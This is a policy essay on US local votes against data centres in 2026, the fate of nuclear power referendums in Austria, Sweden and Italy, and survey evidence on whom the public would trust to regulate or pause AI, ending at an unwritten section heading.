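Voters in Harwood, North Dakota, a city of fewer than 1,000 residents, rejected a measure that would have required an independent technical review, a public hearing and written findings before the city approved a large industrial project. The vote was 325 to 105, according to *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers* (Greenwood, 2026). That headline overstates the result, because the measure would not have affected the data centre that Applied Digital was already building there. Mayor Blake Hankey opposed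 the measure because it could have affected other businesses and would have been expensive for such a small city.

If being shut out of decisions reliably made people demand more control, the measure should have won easily in Harwood. The mayors of Harwood and neighbouring Fargo signed nondisclosure agreements with Applied Digital in July 2025. Michael Swartz, who led the campaign for the measure, says residents learned of the project only about three weeks before construction began that September (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘Like being hit between the eyes with a sledgehammer’*). Applied Digital says it holds town halls and other meetings beyond what the law requires.

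Swartz blames the defeat partly on a ballot summary that made the measure sound burdensome, and on mailers that the regional chamber of commerce helped fund, according to Minot Daily News' *Residents challenge narrative behind data center vote* (2026). Both could have mattered, though losing campaigners often blame the other side's campaign. Some voters may also have wanted the jobs, or seen little use in a review process that came too late to affect the project they disliked.

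### What voters were objecting to

No published poll appears to have asked people why they voted as they did on these measures. National surveys measure how widespread the opposition is but provide less information about its causes. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact*, a survey of 1,330 adult citizens in February and March 2026, 49% opposed new data centres in their area, including 31% who strongly opposed them. Another 21% were in favour, and 30% were neutral.

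*Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that 76% of voters in a November NBC News exit poll would oppose a new data centre in their community. That is 27 points higher than in the Annenberg survey in the spring, but opposition may not have risen that much. Among the people in the Annenberg survey who took a side, 70% were opposed, so much of the gap could come from how the two polls treated people without a firm view. The exit poll also covered only people who had voted, at the end of a campaign in which many candidates attacked data centres.

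In the same exit poll, 56% of respondents rated AI and data centres as a major or crucial influence on their choice for Congress. AI came last of 13 issues in the September poll, but someone who ranks other issues higher can still call AI a major factor when a pollster asks about it directly. The exit poll question also combined AI with data centres, so the answers can't show which of them mattered.

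Most reported objections are to data centres' local effects. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists demand for water and electricity, land use, and noise from cooling systems and generators. Electricity bills may matter most. An organiser who knocked on doors in northern Florida told Mahoney that people nearly always brought up utility bills and data centres. In the Annenberg survey, only 14% expected AI to have a positive effect on household utility costs.

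Tax breaks are another grievance. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) cites an estimate that Texas' sales tax exemption for data centres will cost the state nearly $3.3 billion. A Texas organiser told Ruddock that rural voters resented officials who closed schools for lack of money while giving billions to data centres. This complaint is partly about control, because it concerns who decides how to spend public money. But it could disappear if the companies had to pay the tax, even if residents still had no say.

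Campaigners often argue that residents want a say. Stephanie Justice, of the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Schulz that voters were tired of learning about data centres long after companies had planned them. Her organisation campaigns for transparency about data centres, so one would expect it to favour this explanation. Residents in Harwood and Janesville made the same complaint, but people who organise petitions may care more about process than their neighbours do.

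The results are a rough test of whether voters mainly wanted a say. If they did, measures that gave them one should have done at least as well as measures aimed directly at data centres. The table compares the share of votes for the more restrictive side. The Illinois figures come from Miller's *Voters overwhelmingly reject data centers in local referenda* (2026), and the Wilmington figure comes from The Highland County Press' *Data centers go 0-for-21 in ballot initiatives around Ohio*.

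| Place | Subject of the vote | Share for the restrictive side |
|---|---|---|
| Chouteau Township, Illinois | Whether to support data centres (advisory) | 83% |
| Trenton, Ohio | Ban above 25 megawatts | 80% |
| Wilmington, Ohio | Rezoning four sites to allow data centres | About 80% |
| Joliet, Illinois | Whether to approve AI data centres (advisory) | Nearly 80% |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin (April) | Referendums on large tax districts | 66% |
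| Janesville, Wisconsin | Referendums on large projects at one site | 63% |
| Harwood, North Dakota | Reviews and hearings for large projects | 24% |

The three measures about process did worse, which suggests that many people object to data centres themselves and would not be satisfied with a hearing. The comparison is weak, though, because these measures also covered other kinds of development, business groups fought them, and the towns differ in many ways. A ban also gives residents control, and that control is more certain than what a hearing gives them.

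The Wisconsin village of DeForest provides some evidence against the idea that opponents only want compensation. It rejected a $12 billion data centre even though the developer offered wider-ranging community investments and protections than any had before, according to *Why Madison Suburb of DeForest Shot Down $12 Billion Data Center Project* (Kertscher, 2026). However, people might turn down a generous offer because they don't believe the developer will keep its promises, or because no payment would make up for the noise.

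It is hard to tell how much of the opposition is to AI itself. A town can't decide how OpenAI trains its models, so a resident who wants AI stopped may vote against a data centre because it is the only part of the industry they can vote on. Shobita Parthasarathy, a public policy professor, suggests something similar in *Blue Tsunami’s Clearest Takeaway* (Mansoor, 2026), saying the vote gave people a tangible way to fight back. She lists energy bills, the environment and health among people's concerns, along with anger at the power of technology billionaires.

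In Illinois, Joliet asked voters about data centres that power artificial intelligence, while Chouteau and three neighbouring townships asked about data centres in general. Opposition was nearly 80% in Joliet and between 74% and 83% in the townships, so mentioning AI made no obvious difference. Most voters may have been objecting to something other than AI, or they may have already known what the buildings were for.

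A survey experiment could separate these motives by asking people about a planned building that uses the same land, water and power in every version. Researchers would randomly vary whether it was an AI data centre, a data centre for hospital records or a factory, whether local electricity bills would rise, and whether residents could veto it. If people opposed the AI version much more than the others even when bills stayed flat, that would be evidence that they oppose AI itself.

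### Why a town can act

These votes are a clear case of collective agency, because residents set a goal, acted on it together and could see the result. They were deciding about a place they knew, and they only had to sign a petition and vote. In Wilmington, opponents needed 1,122 valid signatures to challenge the rezoning for a $6 billion data centre, according to Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*. Supporters of a statewide ban in Ohio needed 413,487 and missed the July deadline.

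The votes can also have quick, visible results. Trenton's vote blocked the city's plan to annex 600 acres for an Amazon data centre (Nissley, 2026, *Trenton votes to ban data centers*). Piqua's residents banned data centres and recalled the mayor and two city commissioners who had backed Meta's project.

Trenton's officials refused to put the ban on the ballot, so the petitioners sued (DeLancey, 2026, *'They are afraid'*). The Ohio Supreme Court unanimously ruled that the city had to hold the vote (Kasler, 2026, *Data center ban in southwest Ohio city must go before voters*). The petitioners had little reason to feel that officials responded to them, but they evidently thought they could win by acting together.

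This fits group-based control theory, since a petition committee resembles the task groups that students identified with more strongly after recalling a lack of control. But nobody measured how powerless residents felt before they joined a campaign or voted. Residents who expected higher electricity bills had reason to vote for a ban even if they felt in control of their lives.

### What a town cannot decide

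The 77% share against data centres doesn't measure national opinion, because the towns that voted are not a random sample of the country. Of the 38 measures on Ballotpedia's list in September, 31 had reached the ballot through citizen petitions, according to Montminy. Places where few people minded data centres were unlikely to hold a vote. In Joplin, Missouri, for example, opponents collected about 2,800 signatures when they needed about 5,000.

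The votes also leave out some places with strong opposition. A judge in Independence, Missouri, ruled that a tax incentive for a data centre was not subject to a referendum. The Ohio Supreme Court blocked a Wilmington ballot measure to restrict data centres (Shakur, 2026, *Ohio Supreme Court blocks Wilmington data center ballot measure*). Opposition in Ohio also extends beyond the towns that voted, with 71% of Ohioans favouring a temporary ban on new data centres in an October poll by Bowling Green State University.

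A company that loses a vote in one town can build in another, so local bans may move data centres without reducing their number. The next town may also have less money or organisation to resist. Relocating becomes harder if whole states impose restrictions. Stanciuc cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that the states likely to do so have about 45% of the country's planned data-centre capacity.

Banning data centres gives a town no control over the AI its residents encounter. Employers can still use AI to screen their job applications, and companies can still train more powerful models elsewhere. A ban may therefore restore residents' sense of control over their town but not over AI. A vote against a data centre also does not show that a voter supports the national bill to pause advanced AI, which would restrict the systems themselves.

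### Lawsuits and further votes

The developer Prologis, which was already building a data centre in Trenton, challenged the city's ban in federal court within ten days of the vote. It argues that the ban is unconstitutional and can't apply to a project that already has permits (Nissley, 2026, *Developer sues Trenton over voter-approved data center ban*). Construction has continued, according to *Prologis sues Trenton over voter-approved data center restrictions* (Knobel, 2026).

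On 19 November, a group of residents asked to join the case. Their lawyers argued that the city and Prologis "actually share a common goal" even though they are opposing parties (Nissley, 2026, *Trenton residents intervene to protect voter-approved data center ban after developer's challenge*). Trenton had earlier refused to hold the vote, which gives residents some reason to doubt that it will defend the ban vigorously. If Prologis wins only on its permits, the ban could still apply to later projects. If the court finds the whole ban unconstitutional, developers could use the ruling against similar bans elsewhere.

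Business groups have also sued Port Washington over its referendum requirement. State legislatures could be a greater threat to local limits than lawsuits, because towns get most of their powers from state law and a legislature can often override local rules.

However, Mansoor reports that the newly elected governors of Georgia, Ohio and Texas promised moratoriums on new data centres. The Texas moratorium would last until the state passed laws on water, electricity, air and property rights. None of these conditions concerns what AI systems can do, so Texas could pass all of these laws and then allow construction of the largest AI data centres in the country. Greg Abbott, the Texas governor who lost, had already told the state's environmental regulator in September to halt data centre permits. Ruddock cautions that a statewide victory rarely depends on a single issue.

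Two more towns are due to vote in December, Mandan, North Dakota, on a ban and Clarksville, Arkansas, on bonds for two data centres. Supporters of the statewide ban in Ohio are aiming to get it on the November 2027 ballot. If it passes, a developer that loses a vote in one Ohio town will no longer be able to build a large data centre in another.

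## Nuclear power referendums: how long popular technology bans last

The local data-centre bans are a month old, and no country has halted AI development for long enough to show whether such a policy would last. Policy on nuclear power has a longer record. Austria, Sweden and Italy held referendums on it between 1978 and 2011, and their policies have since diverged. Their histories help to explain how long a policy survives changes of government, events and public mood.

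### Austria's unused plant

On 5 November 1978, Austrians voted on a law that would allow the finished Zwentendorf nuclear plant to start operating. Surf Wiki's *1978 Austrian nuclear power referendum* gives 1,606,777 votes against and 1,576,709 in favour, or 50.5% to 49.5%. The plant would have opened if about 15,000 of the people who voted against had voted in favour instead. Because many people didn't vote, those who voted against made up less than a third of the electorate.

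Few Austrians had questioned nuclear power before the mid-1970s, according to Bayer's *Die Ablehnung der Kernenergie in Österreich*, a study of the anti-nuclear movement and the debates in parliament. In 1976 the government launched public information evenings, assuming that sceptics simply lacked facts. Opponents filled the halls and presented the plant as something politicians, scientists and power companies had imposed on citizens. The complaints about data centres in Harwood and Janesville are similar. Support for nuclear power was higher the further people lived from a nuclear site. In Vorarlberg, where residents had already fought a planned Swiss plant across the border, 84% voted no.

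But Bayer thinks party tactics decided the result. The conservative People's Party, then in opposition, had withdrawn its support for the plant in 1977, according to Haus der Geschichte Österreich's *Preventing the Nuclear Power Plant*. The Social Democratic government called the referendum to avoid taking sole responsibility for the plant, and Chancellor Bruno Kreisky hinted that he might resign if he lost. The People's Party told its supporters to follow their consciences, and many who favoured nuclear power stayed at home.

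In December 1978, parliament unanimously banned nuclear power. Opinion then swung back, and polls in the early 1980s showed a clear majority in favour of nuclear power. The Social Democrats tried to hold a second referendum. One of their members told parliament in March 1985 that more than 350 nuclear plants were running around the world without a catastrophe. Parliament voted 91 to 90 for the new referendum, short of the two-thirds majority required. The People's Party voted against it as a bloc, although many of its politicians wanted the plant to open.

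That same month, the plant's owners agreed to liquidate the company. The total cost came to 14 billion schillings, or about €1.02 billion, according to Zwentendorf's *After the referendum*. Thirteen months later, a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in the Soviet Union, and leaders of both main parties soon declared the project dead. The ban is still in force. Before Chernobyl, it had survived several years in which most Austrians favoured nuclear power, largely because the two parties could not agree on how to lift it.

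### Sweden's slow phase-out

Sweden's referendum in March 1980 offered voters three ways to phase out nuclear power and no option to keep it permanently. Parliament had called the vote after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. According to *The Chernobyl plant*, a history by the Swedish power company Vattenfall, two of the options promised to end nuclear power as quickly as possible while maintaining the electricity needed for "employment and welfare". The third would have stopped construction and closed every reactor by 1990.

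In Sweden's 1980 nuclear power referendum, the two slower phase-out options won 18.9% and 39.1% of the vote, the faster one won 38.7%, and 3.3% of voters left their ballots blank (Kireev, *Sweden. Nuclear Power Referendum 1980*). Almost 97% therefore voted for some kind of phase-out. But the CIA's *Sweden* (1980), a memo written days later, told American officials that 58% had accepted an expansion from six reactors to as many as twelve. Both descriptions are defensible because the slower options let Sweden use reactors it had not yet switched on.

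The condition about employment and welfare gave later governments a reason to wait, since a country always needs electricity for jobs. *Sweden reverses nuclear phase out*, published by NTI, an American organisation that works on nuclear risks, concludes that Sweden never developed a credible long-term policy for ending nuclear power. Sweden did close some reactors, including Barsebäck 2 in June 2005. Around that time, WISE International, a group that opposes nuclear power, acknowledged that Swedes were becoming less averse to it and blamed false claims about its climate benefits.

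Sweden repealed the phase-out in June 2010, but the policy contributed to closures as late as 2020, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Sweden*. Seven reactors have shut, and six still produce about 30% of the country's electricity. The government wants two large new reactors and the equivalent of ten in total by 2045. Regeringskansliet's *Nästa stora steg för ny kärnkraft i Sverige* (2026) reports that the state decided in June to become part-owner of a company that plans to build reactors at Ringhals.

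In late November, four centre-right parties agreed to form a new government and continue the expansion (Cunnane, 2026, *New Swedish government to maintain nuclear focus*). But investors can't be sure that a later government will support it. An official inquiry has proposed compensating companies if political decisions force nuclear plants to close (Regeringskansliet, 2026, *Utredning föreslår ny ersättning för kärnkraft som avvecklas*). This would make another phase-out more expensive, and so perhaps less likely.

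### Italy's two votes

Italians can use a referendum to repeal a law but not to write one. In November 1987, nineteen months after Chernobyl, opponents of nuclear power therefore targeted three provisions in two laws that helped the industry. The first let a committee of ministers choose a plant's site if local councils failed to decide in time, the second paid towns that hosted plants, and the third let the state power company, ENEL, take part in nuclear projects abroad. Each repeal won between 72% and 81% of the vote, on turnout above 65%, according to Giornale di Brescia's *Perché il nucleare può tornare dopo due referendum che hanno detto «no»*.

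Governments chose to close the reactors, though the vote did not require it, according to a legal history by the Camera dei deputati, the lower house of parliament. Governments stopped work on a plant at Montalto di Castro, converted the site to conventional power, and closed the plants that were still running. Electricity customers paid a surcharge to compensate ENEL and its contractors. Italy could manage without the reactors, which had supplied only 4.6% of its electricity in 1986, compared with 69.7% in France, according to the central bank, Banca d'Italia (2026).

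Between 2008 and 2010, Silvio Berlusconi's government passed laws to bring nuclear power back to Italy. Supporters hoped to reduce the high cost of imported energy, and ENEL signed a memorandum on building at least four reactors. The Constitutional Court had already allowed a referendum against these laws when an earthquake and tsunami caused the Fukushima disaster in Japan in March 2011.

Within three weeks, the government suspended its nuclear programme so that it could gather more evidence about safety, and repealed most of the laws in question by decree. Italy's highest appeal court ruled that the decree still allowed a return to nuclear power, so it applied the referendum to the decree instead. Italians who opposed nuclear power now had to vote "yes" to repealing a clause under which the programme would not go ahead.

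In June, 94% of voters backed the repeal, but this figure overstates the opposition to nuclear power. The referendum was valid only if more than half the electorate took part, so supporters of nuclear power had a better chance of winning by staying at home than by voting "no". Turnout was 55%, so about half of all eligible voters backed the repeal.

The Constitutional Court ruled in 2012, in a case about local public services, that parliament may not restore what voters have repealed unless the political situation or the facts have changed enough to justify it. The ruling gives a popular vote some protection without making it permanent, and leaves room to argue over how much has to change.

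Giorgia Meloni's government has passed a new nuclear energy law. The lower house approved it by 155 votes to 86 in June 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *Italian bill on nuclear energy progressing through parliament*, and the Senate gave final approval by 81 to 51 on 23 September. The law gives the government a year to write rules on licensing, safety, waste and sites, but does not authorise any reactors.

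Meloni's government justifies the return to nuclear power by citing climate targets, rising demand for electricity and the risks of relying on imported energy, which Russia's invasion of Ukraine exposed. The environment minister attributed part of the expected demand to AI and data centres (LaPresse, 2026). In a June poll, about 55% of Italians supported next-generation nuclear plants, and support was strongest among people too young to remember Chernobyl (ABC News, *Italy's parliament paves the way for a return to nuclear energy*, 2026). Opposition has softened, though the poll was about newer technology than voters had in mind in 1987.

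The parties still disagree, and in committee an opposition member called the bill a blank cheque for the government (Camera dei deputati, 2026). Italy also has no permanent store for its old nuclear waste, and a small 300-megawatt reactor could cost €3 billion to €6 billion. The law could therefore stay in force without anyone building a reactor.

### What made the difference

| | Austria | Sweden | Italy |
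|---|---|---|---|
| What people voted on | Opening a finished plant | How to phase out nuclear power | Repealing laws that helped nuclear power |
| Result | 50.5% against (1978) | 58% for slower options, 39% for closure by 1990 (1980) | 72–81% for repeal (1987), 94% (2011) |
| Reliance on nuclear power | None | Six reactors, with more on the way | 4.6% of electricity in 1986, none in 2011 |
| Position in 2026 | Ban still in force | Phase-out repealed, six reactors running | No reactors, but a law preparing for their return |

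How much each country relied on nuclear power best fits these outcomes. Austria could keep its ban without replacing any electricity, and Italy had little to replace. Sweden became more dependent after its vote as more reactors came into use, so each closure meant finding another source of power. In the British experiment on AI in government, people reacted strongly to the idea of officials becoming unable to do without AI. Sweden's experience suggests that such dependency also makes it harder to carry out a ban that voters have chosen. This comparison of three countries is not conclusive, because Austria also had the simplest referendum question and, after Chernobyl, political parties that were united on the issue.

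The wording of the question seems to have affected later arguments more than immediate outcomes. Italy's questions were technical, but its whole nuclear industry closed because everyone understood what the voters meant. Swedish politicians could plausibly disagree about what their voters had meant. Austrians had rejected one particular plant, and even politicians who wanted to open it accepted that they would have to ask the voters again.

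Agreement between parties helps a ban last, but a stalemate can also help. Austria's parties disagreed on nuclear power in 1985, and the Social Democrats failed to lift the ban partly because the People's Party had little to gain from helping them. After Chernobyl, no party would benefit from reopening the question. Sweden's parties had no comparable reason to avoid revisiting the phase-out.

Accidents strengthened opposition to nuclear power in all three countries, but their timing was a matter of chance. If Chernobyl had happened ten years later, Austria might have had time to try again to open a nuclear plant. The problems caused by doing without nuclear power, by contrast, tend to build up gradually, as energy bills rise and climate targets become harder to meet. A ban that depends on people remembering an accident may therefore weaken as younger voters replace those who lived through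 it.

### How a narrow majority lasted

Austria shows that a ban can last even when the vote for it is narrow. A simple majority of voters was enough to keep the plant shut, but opening it later would have required two-thirds of parliament and another referendum. Opening it also became less practical once the owners began selling the fuel and the trained staff left for other jobs.

The survival of Austria's ban is weak evidence that narrow votes usually last. If the People's Party had let its members vote freely in 1985, Austrians might have had a second referendum while most of them favoured nuclear power. Italy's parliament returned to the issue twice, even though much larger majorities had voted against nuclear power there.

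A ban on AI would probably need similar protection to survive a change in public opinion. The Sanders–Casar bill has none, since a later Congress could repeal its ban on superintelligence with an ordinary law. But a ban that is harder to lift might stay in place even if new evidence showed that the technology was safe.

### Where AI differs from reactors

Banning superintelligence would resemble Austria's refusal to open a new plant, because nobody relies on superintelligence yet. Banning the AI that employers and hospitals already use would put a government in Sweden's position, with a strong reason to delay.

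The comparison with nuclear power fails most clearly because AI models can be copied. Austria kept nuclear power out by leaving one plant shut. A trained AI model is a set of computer files, and once a company publishes them, people can copy and run the model in any country with suitable computers. A ban on developing new models would leave those copies in use. Nuclear bans have a milder version of this problem, since Italy became one of Europe's largest importers of nuclear electricity from neighbouring countries, though importing electricity does not enable anyone to copy the reactor.

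Competition also makes an AI ban harder to sustain than a nuclear power ban. France's reactors added little to the disadvantage Italy faced by having none. But if China developed far more capable AI during an American pause, the United States could fall behind economically and militarily, and each Chinese advance could turn more Americans against the pause. People who think the main danger comes from AI itself can reply that racing China would only increase that danger. Fallout from Chernobyl reached countries that had no say in how the Soviet Union ran its reactors, and an AI disaster could also cross borders. These risks are a good argument for an international agreement, but a country that paused alone could still fall behind.

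Reactors are also slow to build, which helps nuclear bans last. According to Banca d'Italia, the Flamanville 3 reactor in France was 11 years late and cost more than three times its original budget. A government that lifts a nuclear ban may leave office long before a reactor opens, which gives opponents time to restore the ban. An AI company that kept its computers and staff during a pause could resume training almost immediately.

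But the largest AI training sites, like nuclear plants, are few, fixed and visible. The data centre that Meta planned in Piqua could use more power than all of Italy's nuclear plants could produce in 1986. Inspectors could find such a site as easily as a reactor, and they could stop companies from training larger models there without tracking copies of existing ones. A ban on building the most powerful new systems would therefore be more like a nuclear ban than a ban on using AI would be.

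However, a data centre's purpose is harder to see from outside than a reactor's. The same building can train a model one month and run a social network the next, so inspectors would need to know what the computers were doing. A rule that covered only the largest sites would also miss increasingly powerful systems as training methods improved, as would the Sanders–Casar bill's computation threshold.

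## Who the public would accept as governing AI

Any pause or ban on AI needs somebody to write the rules, enforce them and decide when to lift them. People who agree that AI is moving too fast may disagree about who should do this, or may trust nobody to do it.

### Strong views on safety, weak views on who provides it

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports a conjoint experiment run in seven countries in December 2025. Each of the 14,239 participants compared nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI, three each about the workplace, policing and warfare. The proposals varied at random in whether they aimed to strengthen people's safety or technological innovation, whether government authorities or technology firms would develop the rules, and whether the rules would be national or international. Participants chose one proposal from each pair and rated both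 from 1 to 7.

Participants were 12.5 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it aimed at safety. Government authorship and international reach each added only 2.9 points.

These figures understate how often people chose each feature when the two proposals differed on it. In about 43% of pairs, both proposals had the same purpose, so purpose could not decide the choice. Among the other 57%, the effect of safety is 12.5 ÷ 0.57, or about 22 points, so people chose safety over innovation by about 61% to 39%. By the same calculation, they chose government over technology firms, and international over national rules, by only about 52.5% to 47.5%.

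Even that slight preference for government seems to have developed during the survey. It was 4.0 points stronger in the second set of comparisons, and 2.9 points stronger in the third, than in the first. If the average was 2.9 points, the preference in the first set was less than one point. People may have come to favour government as they thought about the question, or the repetition may have influenced them.

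The ratings suggest that people would tolerate many arrangements. The researchers' estimates imply an average rating of about 4.8 out of 7 for the most popular combination, international safety rules from governments, and about 4.5 for the least popular, national rules that technology firms write to promote innovation. But averages can hide a minority who find a proposal unacceptable, and the experiment had no option to pause AI, ban it or leave it unregulated.

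The table shows, in percentage points, how much each feature changed the chance that people chose a proposal. A negative number means people preferred the alternative.

| Country | Safety rather than innovation | Government rather than firms | International rather than national |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 22.2 | 5.2 | 3.4 |
| Germany | 21.0 | 5.7 | 4.2 |
| United States | 16.8 | 2.8 | 0.4 (not significant) |
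| South Africa | 14.2 | −3.0 (not significant) | 7.0 |
| Brazil | 9.3 | −2.6 | 4.6 |
| India | 3.0 (not significant) | 1.6 (not significant) | 5.4 |
| China | 1.3 (not significant) | 10.5 | −4.0 |

Chinese participants cared far more about who makes the rules than about what the rules are for. Some may have been reluctant to tell a survey company that they preferred someone other than the government. Brazilians slightly preferred technology firms. Lundgren and Tallberg relate this to earlier research showing that people favour non-state alternatives where the state is less able to govern complex technology.

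The preference for safety varied little by use, ranging from 11.8 points for policing to 13.7 for warfare. Views on who should govern varied more. People had no clear preference between government and firms for AI in the workplace, but they preferred government by 4.6 points for policing and 3.4 for warfare. Since one country's rules can't stop another country from using AI weapons, it makes sense that international rules were most popular for warfare, at 5.0 points, compared with about 2 for the other two uses.

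### Wanting rules from a government people doubt

Most Americans want their government to do more to regulate AI, but most also doubt that it will regulate well. Weingarten (2026) reports in *Most Americans say government regulates AI ‘too little,’ survey shows* that nearly two-thirds of respondents to a University of Pennsylvania survey, including majorities of both parties, said the government had done "too little" to regulate AI. Gottfried and colleagues found in February 2026 that 67% of Americans had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively.

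| Little or no confidence in | Year | All adults | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US government to regulate AI effectively | 2024 | 62% | 70% | 54% |
| | 2026 | 67% | 61% | 74% |
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 2024 | 59% | 60% | 59% |
| | 2026 | 59% | 53% | 65% |

More people doubted the government than doubted companies, yet Americans in the conjoint experiment slightly preferred government rules. These results are compatible because Pew's questions set different standards. A person can expect the government to regulate clumsily and companies to act selfishly, and still prefer government rules. A CBS News poll of 2,064 adults in May 2026 supports this reading. Two-thirds thought government policy would probably or certainly not ensure appropriate use of AI, but large majorities also thought companies were promoting AI to gain power and to replace workers.

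Republicans and Democrats switched positions on federal regulation of AI after the presidency changed hands, as they did on AI itself. In a January 2026 Fox News poll, 63% of voters lacked confidence in federal regulation of AI, but 57% of supporters of President Trump's MAGA movement were confident in it. Trust in an agency that depends on public support could shift from one party's voters to the other's whenever the White House changes parties.

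Labow reports that 39% of adults in the September AP-NORC poll said neither party could be trusted to handle AI well, so voting for the other party would not give them a government they trust on the issue. Another 23% trusted the Democrats more, and 21% the Republicans. Thirty-one percent approved of how Trump was dealing with AI.

People who want the government to act but doubt its competence might prefer a simple ban to licensing, because a ban leaves less to officials. Outsiders could also spot some violations, such as a company announcing a banned system.

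Even a ban would require the public to trust officials, who would have to decide which systems count as superintelligence while companies lobbied over the definition. The Sanders–Casar bill also relies on licensing, so voters who like its ban because it leaves little to officials would still have to trust a new department.

The available evidence gives little support to the idea that distrust makes bans more attractive. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people with high and low trust in government were about equally likely to agree that AI requires regulation, once the researchers accounted for perceived risk and other traits. In the 2023 American survey that Bullock and colleagues analysed, trust in governments was only weakly related to support for bans. Neither study asked people to choose between a ban and a licensing agency, so neither tests the idea directly. Researchers could do so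 by randomly telling some people that companies had captured a licensing agency, then letting everyone choose between a ban, licences and no new rules. If the idea is right, the people told about the capture should move from licences to the ban rather than to no new rules.

### Whether a small amount of control is enough

If people want to stop AI because they have no say over it, giving them a say should reduce that demand. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), a well-known study of control over algorithms, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked people to forecast students' scores on a standardised test, with a bonus for accuracy. Participants could rely on a statistical model they knew was imperfect. About a third chose to use the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, compared with about three-quarters when they could adjust each forecast by up to ten percentile points.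 In a further experiment, a limit of two points worked about as well as a limit of ten.

These participants wanted some control but didn't much mind how little. That is encouraging for a company designing software but more troubling for a government, because a nearly meaningless consultation might satisfy people just as a nearly meaningless adjustment did, at least until they notice that it changed nothing. Participants also had little at stake and could decline to use the tool, unlike job applicants whom an employer rejects using AI.

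Control over when to use AI doesn't remove all discomfort with it. Harari and Amir (2025), in *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening*, asked 761 American workers to imagine preparing a presentation for a client. In the scenario, either a colleague or ChatGPT helped them, with or without being asked. The researchers then measured self-threat, which here means feeling less competent or independent. Unrequested help was more threatening than requested help, but requested help from ChatGPT was still more threatening than requested help from a colleague.

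In a second, preregistered experiment with 571 people, the AI either offered help and waited for an answer, or gave the help automatically. People did not find one version significantly more threatening than the other, although Harari and Amir had thought that a chance to refuse might make the offer less threatening. Both versions were more threatening than help people had asked for. On this evidence, who starts the interaction matters more than whether people can say no. Governments and employers usually introduce AI first and offer an opt-out later, if at all.

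Self-threat differs from a felt loss of control. A worker can feel fully in charge of ChatGPT and still be embarrassed to need it. Neither set of experiments included questions about restricting AI.

The data-centre votes show that people who are given a say may use it to stop things. Voting against data centres may have made some residents less interested in a national pause, because they have protected their own town, and others more interested, because they have learned that they can win. Surveying the same residents before and after a vote would show which reaction is more common.

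### What deliberation could add

In a deliberative poll, researchers survey a random sample of people, give them balanced information, let them question experts and discuss the subject in small groups, and then survey them again. In 2023, Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab held one for Meta on how AI chatbots should behave, including how they should give advice, with more than 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Questions like these assume that chatbots will exist, so the answers can't show whether taking part reduces the demand to stop AI. Meta makes chatbots, so it has an interest in limiting the discussion to how they behave.

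In 2019, British citizens' juries in Coventry and Manchester spent several days considering whether AI should have to explain its decisions if that made it less accurate. They favoured accuracy in healthcare, but in recruitment and criminal justice they valued explanations at least as much. Their answers varied more by use than those in the conjoint experiment, where the preference for safety was nearly the same for every use. Deliberation may not explain the difference, because the jurors were also asked a more specific question.

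To learn whether having a say reduces the demand to stop AI, researchers would need to separate its effect from that of information. People who hear from experts for a weekend might change their minds about a pause even if nobody intends to act on their views. One group could receive only the information, while a second also discussed it and made recommendations that a legislature had promised to vote on. If both groups changed their minds equally, the information would be the more likely cause. If only the second group became more willing to let AI development continue, that would be good evidence that feeling powerless was part of their objection.

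Deliberation does not necessarily make people more moderate. Participants who had never heard of technical loss of control might leave more alarmed than they arrived, and with better reasons for their alarm. A government that organises an assembly to calm the public could therefore receive a well-argued demand for a ban.

### Federal attempts to override state laws

States have passed many of the existing rules on AI in the United States. Congress can override state laws by passing a federal law on the same subject, which is called preemption. In November 2025, Republicans in Congress were again circulating a proposal to stop states from enforcing their AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*).

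Drafts from 2026 also offer federal rules. In June, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan drafted a House bill that would override state AI laws for three years. A safety group objected that it did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In September, Senate negotiators went further with a draft that would override state laws and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). It would also give AI companies a duty of care, meaning a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to avoid harm.

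There is a democratic case for overriding state laws. A company usually offers the same AI model across the country, so a strict law in California can affect people in Ohio who had no vote on it. Congress represents people in both states. A federal agency could also hire experts that a small state could not afford, and companies would have one set of rules instead of fifty.

Distrust of the federal government weakens this case. If about two-thirds of Americans doubt that it can regulate AI effectively, giving it sole responsibility removes an alternative that some of them may trust more. A Democrat who expects nothing from a Republican administration may have confidence in a Democratic governor, as a Republican may in a Republican governor when a Democrat is president. State laws also protect people if the federal government fails to act. If state laws are suspended for three years and the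 federal agency does nothing, states can't step in, and AI can change a lot in that time.

Whether people would accept losing state laws depends largely on what replaces them. The Senate draft would create a power to block models, which most voters who want safety would probably welcome, even if it overrode some state laws. A proposal that only removed state laws would leave more decisions to companies, against the wishes of people who want more government regulation. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) points out that members of the new Congress want strict rules but that Trump, who favours a light touch, could veto them. Londono sees this as an opportunity to pass light rules. If such a compromise also overrode stricter state laws, people who already think the government has done too little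 could end up with less regulation than before.

Some opponents also object to how the federal government is trying to override state AI laws. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, has contested every such attempt since December 2025. It argues that no president or agency can erase these laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Whether or not courts agree, opponents would find an override easier to accept if Congress debated and passed it than if it came by executive order, because their own representatives would have had a vote.

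### The British call to keep humans in control

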